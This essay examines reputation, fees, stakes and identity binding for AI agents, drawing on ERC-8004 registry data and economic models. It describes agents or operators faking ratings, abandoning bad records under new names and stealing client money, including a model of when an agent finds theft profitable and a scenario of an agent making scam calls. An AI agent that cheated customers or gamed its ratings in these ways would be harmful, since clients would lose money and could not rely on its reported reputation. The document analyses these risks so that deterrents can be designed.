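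A shared record can still be useful when copies differ, but it becomes harder to act on. Suppose 10 of the 100 copies have instructions that make them cheat in 10% of their deals, and the other 90 never cheat. If customers deal equally with all of them, the overall rate is still 1% and the first complaint still comes after a median of 69 deals. A customer who then avoids all 100 copies rejects 90 honest ones, while one who avoids only the copy named in the complaint may meet one of the nine other cheats. To do better, customers would need to know which copies have the same instructions.

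### Hanson's clans

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which groups of copies share reputations. Its workers are *ems*, computer emulations of scanned human brains. All the copies of one person form a clan, whose reputation helps employers trust its members. Clans are also units of finance and legal liability. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, which go by single names, such as John, and discriminate against less common clans, much as veterans discriminate against newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

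Clans offer an answer to the problem of short-lived copies. Most em work is done by *spurs*, copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. A spur has no career to protect, but if it steals from an employer, it can damage the prospects of every other member of its clan. Hanson also expects ems to want reliable records of who copied whom, and courts to use archived copies to establish what an em knew and intended, so ending a spur would not destroy all the evidence. In an earlier chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he expects clans to coordinate to show off their members' shared abilities.

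Hanson's forecast is based on economics and other social sciences, and it depends on conditions that AI agents may not meet. A disgraced clan can't easily return as a new one, because every clan descends from the brain scan of a particular human. An operator can rename an AI agent, or change it enough to look different, with almost no effort or expense. Customers in his economy also know which clan they are hiring, whereas customers of AI agents may not be able to tell that agents with separate keys have a common origin.

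Ems also have personal reasons to protect their clans. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson expects copies to feel like the same person if they made a plan together before splitting, and to see themselves more as different people if they openly disagree. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement. The economist Bryan Caplan objects there that robot-like ems would identify mainly with their owners' interests. If AI agents are like that, a copy would protect the shared name only as long as its owner wanted it to, and an owner who decided to abandon the name could tell all the copies to cheat.

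## What has been observed among AI agents so far?

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to use the ERC-8004 standard to register an AI agent on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and to rate agents that others have registered. Because the ledger is public, researchers can see which address made each entry and where that address got its money, but not who controls the address.

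*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess one another without earlier dealings. It has three registries. The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The token can point to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The *reputation registry* stores ratings, each made up of a number and up to two labels for what the number measures. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but a record of it remains, and anyone can attach a reply. The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running the job again or supplying a cryptographic proof that the right program ran.

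The rule on who may rate an agent has changed. The first draft required the agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted a job. This would have kept strangers from leaving ratings, but an agent could still have authorised its own fake customers, and a dishonest agent could have taken a job without authorising the victim's feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, described Sybil attacks as "still possible" under this rule. The contracts now in use have dropped the rule and let any address rate any agent, except the addresses of the agent's owner and approved operators. An owner can get round this exception by opening another address.

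### Registrations without agents

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every agent registration and rating on three blockchains. The registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. By 13 May, they held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. The validation registry was not yet operating on any of the three, so buyers could rely only on the ratings.

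| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Addresses that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The study's abstract describes the services in the third row as live, but the researchers counted every service that a valid file declared, whether or not it worked. The share of agents that a customer could hire may therefore be even lower.

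Many of the files are copies. The same description of a trading agent that works on several blockchains appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, 1% of the owners hold 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is innocent, because platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

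Few of the registered agents have customers who leave ratings. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had no recorded client. Registered agents rarely rated one another, and most ratings came from ordinary accounts outside the registry. A person or a program could control such an account, so this doesn't prove that people wrote the ratings. Agents may also do business without recording it on the blockchain, particularly on Ethereum, where OB-David thinks high fees discourage recording.

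### What a rating can do

The reputation registry doesn't calculate an official score. A buyer chooses which reviewers and labels to count, and the contract returns the average. If a buyer counts everyone, a few ratings can change the result. With ratings capped at 100, an agent that has n ratings averaging m can reach an average of 90 by adding

k = n(90 − m)/10

ratings of 100, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more, which cost about a cent on Base. An agent with 400 ratings at the same average needs 400 more, at a cost of just over a dollar. Xiong and colleagues found that between 68% and 88% of rated agents, depending on the blockchain, could reach 90 with five or fewer.

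In practice, the contracts have no such cap and accept almost any number, positive or negative, so a single rating can move any average to any level. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. A dishonest agent could ruin an honest rival this way for less than six cents, and the rival could escape the false record only by taking a new name.

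Even honest ratings are hard to combine because reviewers use the same field for different things. Some enter a score out of 5, others a score out of 100, and others the agent's revenue in dollars. Comparing only ratings with the same label doesn't always solve this, because ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum mix the first two scales, so a 5 could mean 5 out of 5 or 5 out of 100.

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

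Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be working together by tracing where each one got its first money. A new address needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody usually has to send it some. If one address was the first to fund two reviewers, they put both in the same group. They also followed longer chains, in which one address funds a second, which funds a third, and linked groups that used the same addresses on different blockchains. They then removed all the ratings from the flagged reviewers.

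| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on scores, where others remained | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

A shared funding source is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that one party controls the reviewers. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may both receive it from the exchange's address. Zhang and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but don't describe excluding exchanges. Platforms that give new users money for fees could also create false links. The researchers therefore call the flagged reviewers participants in "candidate" campaigns.

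The test can also miss real campaigns, because an operator can fund each address from a different source or through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues examined contract payments separately and found one operator on Base that had used a contract to fund 80 reviewers. Each reviewer gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

Reviewers' behaviour can be stronger evidence of coordination than shared funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents. Independent customers would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. But 73% of those ratings were exactly 70, an odd score for someone trying to make an agent look excellent. An automated service that tests agents and posts its results from several addresses could produce a similar pattern. On Base, many of the most common rating labels concern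 risk, and thousands of the rated agents have no registration file, so their owners would gain little from praise.

The clearest sign of false praise comes from Ethereum. Buyers are most likely to consider agents with a valid file and a declared service, and 81% of the rated agents in that group had ratings from flagged reviewers. When these agents also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points. On the other two blockchains, flagged ratings lowered the typical score or barely changed it. Coordinated rating therefore seems common, but not every flagged rating should be treated as an attempt to deceive buyers.

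### Did the reviewers buy anything?

Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent or gave it a task, but at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no such proof. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but a buyer can't tell them apart from reviewers who never dealt with the agent.

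On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the 770 ratings that included proof of payment, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs add little credibility because nobody verifies them and a reviewer can enter anything. But they also matched 669 of these ratings to actual payments, so flagged reviewers must have written roughly 600 of the matched ratings. Some cheats may have paid themselves to make their reviews look genuine. The funding test may also have flagged real customers, perhaps because they all got their first money from the same platform.

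### Why this says little about whitewashing

Empty registrations and false ratings don't show how often agents abandon a bad record. A whitewasher would appear in the data as an old identifier that becomes inactive and a new one with no stated connection to it. Researchers could look for such pairs by applying the funding test to the owners of badly rated agents, but the test would miss owners who funded the new address separately.

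Few agents had much of a record to abandon. After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, only about 6,000 of the 173,473 registered agents still had a rating. Whitewashing might therefore have been rare in these months because ratings meant so little, and it could become more common if buyers start to rely on them.

An agent can also leave a bad record behind by working on another blockchain, because each blockchain keeps its own ratings. An agent's file can list its registrations on other blockchains, but nobody checks the list, and an owner can leave out one with bad ratings. Only 629 agents listed registrations on two or more blockchains. Among the 159 that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were practically unrelated. Nearly all of these agents averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their averages on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

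### Later counts

Registrations have multiplied since May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 across 26 blockchains on 3 August. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September. The commercial dashboard ASPERN listed 941,317 in late October, and its *rating changes* listed 2,358,039 at the start of December.

| | Date in 2026 | Registrations | Ratings |
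|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May | 173,473 | 155,300 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 August | 386,665 | 527,270 |
| *Web3 x AI Agents* | 1 September | 530,266 | 505,567 |
| ASPERN | Start of December | 2,358,039 | 911,582 |

These figures don't form a consistent series. Jin and colleagues found fewer registrations on Ethereum and Base in August than Xiong and colleagues found in May, so they must have counted differently. The number of blockchains covered also varies. Still, there is little doubt that registrations have grown quickly, and there is no sign that the number of working agents has kept pace. On 30 November, ASPERN tested 2,088 computers that host agents, and only 279 responded successfully. One computer can host many agents, so this isn't the share of agents that work.

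*Web3 x AI Agents* describes two ways the registries fill up. On BNB Smart Chain, almost 265,000 addresses had registered an average of about 1.2 agents each. According to the paper, this is consistent with people opening many addresses in the hope of getting free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Limiting each address to one agent would prevent bulk registration from a single address, but people could still open many addresses. By December, ASPERN listed more than two million distinct owners, which suggests that such a limit would now affect few registrations.

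People who register agents to get free tokens may not plan to cheat anyone, but they leave behind many old identifiers with nothing bad on record, which cheats could later use.

A small number of reviewers still write many of the ratings. By September, according to *Web3 x AI Agents*, 108 addresses had written all 29,626 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, and one address had written every rating on Gnosis, another blockchain. In ASPERN's December figures, ten addresses account for 34% of all ratings. In the same figures, 92% of rated agents have only one rater, so averaging can't dilute a mistaken or dishonest opinion of them.

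### How much is at stake

Payments between agents are frequent but very small. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents each. That comes to about $7.60 per seller. *Web3 x AI Agents* found only 432,913 payments over the system's whole life, because it counted only those made through one contract. It also found that much of their value came from one day in December 2025, when at least 42% of the volume was the same money moving from address to address. Payment totals can therefore exaggerate real trade, just as registration totals exaggerate the number of agents.

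Xiong and colleagues estimated how much business a good rating might protect on Base. Among agents to which they could attribute at least one payment, the median total received was 70 cents and the average was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating, so buying false praise could be profitable. But in the deterrence condition, both the income at risk and the gain from cheating a customer would be tiny for such an agent. These markets don't yet show whether reputation can restrain an agent that handles large sums.

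### The response from the standard's authors

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after feedback, though they don't say what changed. Ethereum partly anticipated the criticism. It says the standard's role is to make ratings public in a common format, and it expects others to build services that judge the reviewers. On that view, the raw average was never meant to be a trustworthy score. Xiong and colleagues reply that these services don't yet exist at scale. They mention one provider, Helixa, that calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but those scores help only the buyers who use them.

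The researchers recommend several changes to the standard, including a fixed scale for each label, a median in place of the average, and a limit on how much any one reviewer or funder can influence a score. The limit matters more than the median, because an attacker who writes more than half of an agent's ratings can set the median too, and flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base. However, a limit on each funder could penalise honest reviewers who use the same exchange, and an attacker could avoid it by finding more funders. The researchers also want each rating to refer to a payment that the contract can verify. This would exclude most existing ratings, but an attacker could still pay its own agent and then rate it.

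*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a broader change, in which an agent's identity would include its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and its past behaviour, as well as its name and wallet. Buyers could then see when an operator had replaced the model behind a well-rated name. Unless somebody checked these details, buyers would have to rely on operators to describe their agents truthfully.

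### Do the agents respond to ratings?

The registries can't show whether a bad rating changes how an agent behaves. OB-David found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations, but thinks this is probably because they had more chances to get feedback. Even if an agent improved after a complaint, the data wouldn't show whether the model had responded to the rating or the operator had rewritten its instructions.

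Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Wibral's market with language models as sellers, giving every seller the same instructions but making ratings permanent in some markets and erasable in others. If the models returned less money when they could erase their ratings, that would be evidence that they respond to the incentive and recognise the way around it. If they returned the same amount in both, the ratings might be having no effect, even if the sellers were generous. A model trained to be honest could treat customers well whatever happened to its record. If all the sellers were such models, the reputation system would appear to work until someone introduced a model without that training.

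## How large must an entry fee or deposit be?

An operator usually cares about money, whether or not its model responds to ratings. A platform can therefore charge a fee for each new identifier or require a *stake*, a deposit that the operator loses if its agent misbehaves. Both make it more expensive to abandon a bad record, but honest newcomers have to pay too.

### Fees and unequal wealth

Friedman and Resnick describe an entry fee as the simplest way to stop whitewashing without mistreating newcomers. In their game with 10% turnover, the fee has to be 1.11, the same amount a cheat loses by starting again under the dues system. An honest player pays the fee once and earns about 10 over an average stay. Unlike dues, the fee wastes nothing, because whoever collects it can spend it.

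The fee stops working when some players are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, one unit of money is worth one point in the game to a poor player but only a hundredth of a point to a wealthy one, so the fee must be about 111 units to deter the wealthy.

| Fee | Poor player's net gain from joining | Wealthy player's net gain from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 8.9 | 0.99 |
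| 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 111 | −101 | 0 |

No single fee can both keep poor players in and stop wealthy ones from cheating. If a fifth of the players are wealthy and cheat in every period, a fee the poor can afford leaves an average payoff of about 0.8 per period, before subtracting the fee. A fee high enough to stop the cheating drives out the other four fifths, which is a much larger loss. Dues would work better because players give up points rather than money, so being rich doesn't make them easier to bear.

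A cheat's wealth matters less when the cheat is after money. A rich thief who cares little about losing $100 also cares little about stealing $100, so a fee that deters a poor thief can deter a rich one too. Wealth still matters when an operator wants something else, such as revenge, and can easily afford the fee. In either case, a poor newcomer may be unable to pay.

Refunds could make a high fee easier to bear. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing each period's fees equally among the previous period's participants. With a fee of 111 and 10% turnover, each player would receive about 11 per period and get the whole fee back over an average stay. A cheat who kept buying new names would pay far more than it received. But anyone who left early would lose most of the fee, and others would stay just to collect the payments. For a poor player, 11 per period is worth far more than the 1 point earned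 by cooperating. An operator could keep idle agents registered for years to collect the payments, unless the platform required them to do real work.

Some sites make registration slow instead of charging for it. Friedman and Resnick call this wasteful because the newcomer's lost time benefits nobody. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) makes a similar objection to systems in which members must regularly use computing power to prove themselves, even when nobody is attacking. Earlier work had shown that honest members could sometimes use less computing power than an attacker, but this result did not hold when members joined and left quickly.

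### What a fee per name costs a cheat

A small fee may not stop someone from using several names at once. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of names they use. If the other participants use three names in total and each name costs 0.1, one name brings a net gain of 2.4 and two bring 3.8. By the same formula, the most profitable number of names is 14, with a net gain of 6.8. The fee would have to be 1.5 to make a second name unprofitable, and an honest participant would then pay 60% of an expected reward of 2.5.

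*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) is more optimistic about small fees. It studies systems in which members earn and spend tokens, and finds that a modest cost may deter typical users from creating extra names while few others have them. But as more people use extra names, those with only one fall further behind and have more reason to create others.

A cheat may also pay less than the platform expects, because one resource can support several identifiers, as when one phone number verifies more than one account. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) found in *Identity Amortization* that counting a separate cost for each account overstated the true cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. An account that the platform expects to cost a cheat $1 may therefore cost only 23 to 62 cents.

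A single payment at registration also doesn't discourage a cheat from keeping names in reserve. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) proposes that the cost of keeping names active should grow with their number and how long the cheat keeps them. Suppose a cheat wants 50 spare names for three years. A one-off fee of $10 per name would cost $500, while a monthly fee of $1 per name would cost $1,800. However, an honest agent with one name would pay $36 instead of $10.

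A deposit costs an honest agent less than a fee of the same size, because the agent eventually gets it back. Friedman and Resnick mention this alternative but point out that some authority must decide who has misbehaved. A fee doesn't need such an authority, because a cheat has to pay for a new name if buyers avoid the old one.

### The model in *Tempting the Agent*

Gatta and colleagues model how an agent weighs a stake and a good reputation against the money it could steal. A reputation has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), each measured from 0 to 1. Together they determine the *volume*, the value of the business clients entrust to the agent each period.

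In the numerical version, volume is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 has a volume of 0.3. If its maturity rises to 0.9 while its ratings stay the same, its volume triples to 0.9.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Volume entrusted to the agent | 0 to 1 |
| θ | Share of the volume that it can steal | 0.7 |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of volume | 0.06 |
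| k | Cost of starting again after cheating | 0.05 |
| s | Stake, as a share of volume | Varies |
| a | Cost per period of locking up one unit of stake | Varies |
| δ | Discount factor | Varies |

In each period, the agent either works honestly or takes the money. If it works honestly, it earns (f − as)v and chooses how much to spend on quality. Better work brings better ratings, which gradually raise its level, and continued business affects its maturity. If it takes the money, it gains (θ − s)v − k and restarts with its level and maturity both at 0.01. It can then rebuild its reputation or cheat again.

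The agent chooses whichever option has the higher total value, including future income:

V = max { (θ − s)v − k + δV(after restarting), (f − as)v − cost of quality + δV(after honest work) }

V is the value of the agent's present position if it makes the best choice in every later period. Gatta and colleagues chose the baseline values to explore the model rather than estimating them from a real market. With these values, the agent could steal almost 12 times what it earns from one honest period, which reflects an important feature of jobs in which an agent handles clients' money.

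### When a better reputation is more tempting

When reputation changes very slowly, it is easiest to see whether future fees grow faster with reputation than the amount the agent could steal. An honest agent then keeps roughly the same volume for ever, and an agent that restarts stays close to the lowest reputation.

Without a stake, each extra unit of volume lets a thief take 0.7 immediately. The same unit brings an honest agent 0.06 in every period, which is worth 0.06/(1 − δ) today. At a discount factor of 0.9, those fees are worth 0.6, less than the thief can take, so temptation grows with reputation. At 0.95 they are worth 1.2, so it shrinks. The dividing line is

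δ = 1 − f/θ = 1 − 0.06/0.7 ≈ 0.914

An agent's temptation to cheat can grow with its reputation while honesty still pays better. A small agent would steal too little to cover the cost of starting again. The table uses the model's formulas to show where cheating begins to pay, and how large a stake would prevent it at every volume. It assumes that locking up one unit of stake costs 0.03 per period.

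| Discount factor | Value today of honest fees at volume 1 | Without a stake, cheating pays above a volume of | Stake that prevents cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 61% of volume |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | Never pays | None |

At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is the better choice for about 48% of combinations of level and maturity, even though the thief permanently loses nearly all its business. These are the combinations that buyers would find most reassuring. A thief who could rebuild quickly would lose less, but an honest agent would also gain more from improving its record.

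Gatta and colleagues suggest that the discount factor should be closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, because the next fee comes sooner. If so, a busy agent has more reason to stay honest than one that works once a month.

### Choosing the stake

The top row of the table is for an agent that ignores the future, so the stake has to cancel the whole immediate gain from stealing. At full volume, the agent could steal 0.70, but it would pay 0.05 to restart and give up a fee of 0.06, leaving a gain of 0.59. An honest agent also pays 0.03 for each unit it locks up, so the stake has to be slightly larger than the gain, at 0.59/0.97, or about 0.61.

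Gatta and colleagues call this the *myopic* threshold. It prevents theft but doesn't guarantee good work, because an agent can collect its fee and spend as little as possible on quality. They show that a larger stake never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it, because the agent invests in quality to attract more business, and the cost of the stake makes that business less profitable. In this example, a 61% stake uses up about 30% of the fee, and an 8% stake uses up about 4%. Effort also tends to rise with maturity. It tends to fall as ratings improve, because further improvement brings in less extra business.

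The recommended stake is therefore the smallest one that prevents cheating. But a platform can't observe how much an agent values the future. If it sets the stake at 8% because it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose discount factor is 0.8 will still cheat whenever its volume is above about 0.14. Operators planning to leave are the most likely to cheat, and deterring them would require a stake much closer to 61%.

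High capital costs can make a stake less effective. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and each unit of stake costs an honest agent 0.075 per period in lost returns. The present cost of holding that unit for ever is 0.075/0.05, or 1.5 units, while a thief loses only the 1 unit staked. Raising the stake can then make cheating more tempting for an agent with a large volume. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputation changes very slowly, raising the stake can't turn an honest agent into a thief as long as the cost of capital stays below the fee. They leave open what happens when holding the stake costs more than the agent earns.

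They suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses. Interest clearly helps, because it compensates honest owners for tying up their stakes without reducing what a thief loses. The second suggestion is less convincing, since an owner who has little use for an asset may not mind losing it.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, letting reputation change at different speeds. When each period's ratings made up 0.1% of the new score, the results almost matched the formulas, which assume slow change. As this share rose towards 20%, the boundary between honesty and cheating moved away from the one the formulas predict, and in some cases temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. The 0.914 threshold is therefore only a rough guide for a platform where a few recent ratings can change a score substantially.

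In another set of results, with discount factors from 0.925 to 0.975, larger stakes and more patience each generally reduced the share of reputations at which cheating was the better choice. One of the four capital costs, 0.075, exceeds the baseline fee of 0.06 and breaks an assumption behind the proofs, so the results for the other three are better evidence for the theory.

### Starting again or keeping a damaged name

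Gatta and colleagues compare two rules for an agent that cheats. One forces it to restart, and the other lets it keep its name and accept a bad rating. Suppose an agent's level and maturity are both 0.9, and each period's result makes up a tenth of the new score. In their numerical model, a theft counts as a rating of zero, so the level falls to 0.81. The maturity still rises slightly, and the agent loses only about 5% of its business. If it stole in ten consecutive periods, it would still attract about 60% of its original volume, compared with about 1% after a forced restart.

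The formal proof that a forced restart deters an established agent more assumes that the value of each future reputation stays fixed. The computer results don't need that assumption, and they also generally show less cheating under forced restarts. Real buyers might penalize a theft more than this scoring rule does, especially if they read the complaint instead of looking only at the average.

On an open registry, an agent can keep its damaged name or restart under a new one, so the deterrent is only as large as the smaller of the two losses. The option to restart never makes an agent more honest, because the agent can always keep its damaged name instead.

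To get the benefit of a forced restart, buyers would have to stop dealing with a name after one proven theft, whatever its average rating. But this rule would also make false accusations much more damaging.

### Proving that an agent cheated

The model assumes that a thief always loses its stake and an honest agent never does. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests how closely software can meet this assumption. A provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as that its agent will email only people on a list, and deposits money in a blockchain contract. Software logs the agent's actions and sends the customer signed summaries, so the provider can't change the log later undetected. A customer who finds a violation files a claim with a small deposit. An independent verifier checks the log, and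 the contract pays the customer if the claim is valid. The customer also wins if the provider doesn't supply the log within three days.

The system can settle whether an agent sent money to a forbidden account, but not whether an article was defamatory, because that takes judgment. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) likewise sorts harms into those a contract can settle, those that need arbitration, and those it excludes.

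On three benchmarks, the system caught violations in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents kept better records of what users had authorised. It wrongly reported violations in 6.7% of 298 clean runs, or 7.4% with the better records. The tests covered mistakes and attacks by outsiders, but not theft planned by an operator. A dishonest operator might be harder to catch, because the system relies on the provider to install the recording software correctly.

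Errors like these can make a large stake unworkable. For example, with the baseline values at full volume and an agent that ignores the future, the stake must be at least 0.59/(p − e − a), where p is the chance that a thief loses its stake and e is the chance that an honest agent loses its stake by mistake. The last column adds the cost of false alarms to the cost of locked capital.

| Thieves punished | Honest agents punished | Stake needed | Cost to an honest agent per period |
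|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 61% of volume | 1.8% of volume |
| 79.8% | 7.4% | 85% | 8.8% |
| 63.6% | 6.7% | 109% | 10.6% |

An honest agent earns only 6% of volume, so it would lose money in both of the lower rows. The problem is worse for an honest agent that cares about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 6.7% chance of a false alarm in every period, its expected losses are worth about 67% of a stake today. A thief who is caught 63.6% of the time loses less than that on average, so raising the stake would hurt the honest agent more than the thief. The illustration assumes that customers file a claim whenever the system would support it, which is plausible if they receive the money.

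A platform can reduce the need for a stake by letting agents hold less of their clients' money. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding an agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. If the agent never touches the client's other money, escrow may be enough. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, halving the share an agent can steal, from 0.7 to 0.35, lowers the critical discount factor from 0.914 to 0.829.

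When an agent must handle a client's money before anyone can check the result, *Quantifying Trust* adds an underwriter, who promises to cover a loss in return for a premium. In one example, a client who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars pays a premium of 20 cents, and the agent deposits $1. In the paper's simulation, the underwriter asks for almost no deposit when the estimated risk is low and nearly the full amount when it is high. This could let honest agents with good records lock up little capital. But an underwriter who knows nothing about a newcomer may have to treat it as high-risk, which would be another newcomer penalty.

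### Who can afford to start?

Even an accurate judge doesn't help newcomers who can't raise the deposit. Suppose an agent handles one $100 job a day, earns $6 on each, and must deposit $61 per job. If the platform keeps each deposit for 30 days in case of a complaint, the agent needs $1,830 before it gets the first one back. A large operator can draw on savings, but a small one may have to borrow at a high rate. In the model, financing a 61% deposit costs about a tenth of the fee if capital costs 1% per period. If capital costs a little over 9%, financing the deposit needed to prevent theft takes the whole fee.

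*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for an economy of AI agents, lists two related problems for future work. The first is setting penalties that deter misconduct without discouraging participation. The second is checking that the required stakes don't shut out any type of agent.

The deposit also has to grow with the number of copies working under one name. A fee per identifier doesn't grow this way, because an operator pays the same whether it runs one copy or a hundred. The stake in Gatta and colleagues' model does, as long as the platform adds up the business of all the copies and collects the extra deposit before they take more jobs.

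In the system built by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, one deposit covers every customer who relies on the same promise. In their example, the deposit is 1 ether, the currency of Ethereum, and each claim pays 0.1 ether, so the deposit can pay ten claims. If 100 copies of an agent broke the promise at once, 90 customers would have to wait until somebody added more money. Customers can check the balance before they hire the agent, but the money may be gone by the time they claim.

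The provider can also take back its own deposit by posing as a customer, making its agent break the promise and collecting the payments before real customers file their claims. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues expect this to work only once, because everybody can see that the deposit has gone and the provider loses its reputation. But losing its reputation deters the provider only if it can't make a new deposit under another name.

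## Can an agent's identity be tied to something it cannot replace?

A provider that empties its own deposit can open another account and put down a new deposit. Fees and deposits make this cost money but don't prevent it. *Identity binding* is meant to prevent it by tying an identifier to something scarce, such as a person, a registered company or a piece of hardware, so that a cheat who abandons one name can't easily get another.

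### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick propose *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary gives each person at most one identifier per *arena*, which might be a single auction site or a whole family of support groups. The identifier is still a pseudonym, but someone who ruins its reputation can't get another identifier for that arena.

If the intermediary kept a list of who had which pseudonym, everyone would have to trust it with the list. Friedman and Resnick avoid this with a *blind signature*, which they explain using an envelope and carbon paper:

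1. Ann writes her new identifier on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks her signature and makes sure that she has never asked for an identifier before. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
3. Ann opens the returned envelope and shows the signed letter to other members as proof that her identifier is genuine.

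The intermediary knows that Ann has an identifier but not which one. Online, arithmetic replaces the paper. Suppose Ann's identifier is 5 and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. These numbers are far too small to be secure, but they show the method. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and keeps that exponent secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which should give back the original number.

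Ann picks a secret number, 2, and multiplies her identifier, 5, by its cube, 8. This gives 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The intermediary signs the 7 and returns 28. Ann divides by her secret 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28. Other identifiers, combined with other secret numbers, would also have produced 7, so it can't tell that the trader using identifier 5 is Ann. It could still guess by seeing which new identifier appears just after her request, so Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random time before using a new identifier.

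Members may also use ordinary identifiers, which they can replace. But if everyone refuses to cooperate with members who use them, the only reason to prefer an ordinary identifier is to be able to abandon a record. Choosing the lifetime identifier therefore commits a member to keeping their record. In Friedman and Resnick's game, this restores nearly all the cooperation possible with fixed names, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment at first. Unlike an entry fee, the scheme works even when some players are much richer than others.

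The strength of the commitment depends on how far people refuse to deal with ordinary identifiers. Wibral's buyers kept sending money to new players even though they lost money on average by doing so. If real buyers were as lenient, a cheat with a ruined lifetime identifier could carry on under ordinary ones. Lost keys are another difficulty. When someone asks for a replacement, the intermediary doesn't know which identifier to cancel, and the request could come from a cheat who wants a second name.

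### What can software have only one of?

*Proof of personhood* systems check that each account belongs to a different human, using biometrics or a network of people who know one another. Xia and colleagues argue that neither method works for AI agents, because an operator can copy an agent's abilities at almost no cost. They suggest that an agent's uniqueness might instead be established by a model's fingerprint, a statement from the operator or a stake, but find that no current standard provides a way to count distinct agents.

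In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as past incidents, documentation of the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several companies. Each sub-agent's ID points back to the original agent, so police who trace one call can find the agent and user behind all the calls.

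These IDs help investigators, but anyone can get a new one by starting a new chat. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new session, which recreates much of the old agent without a link to its ID.

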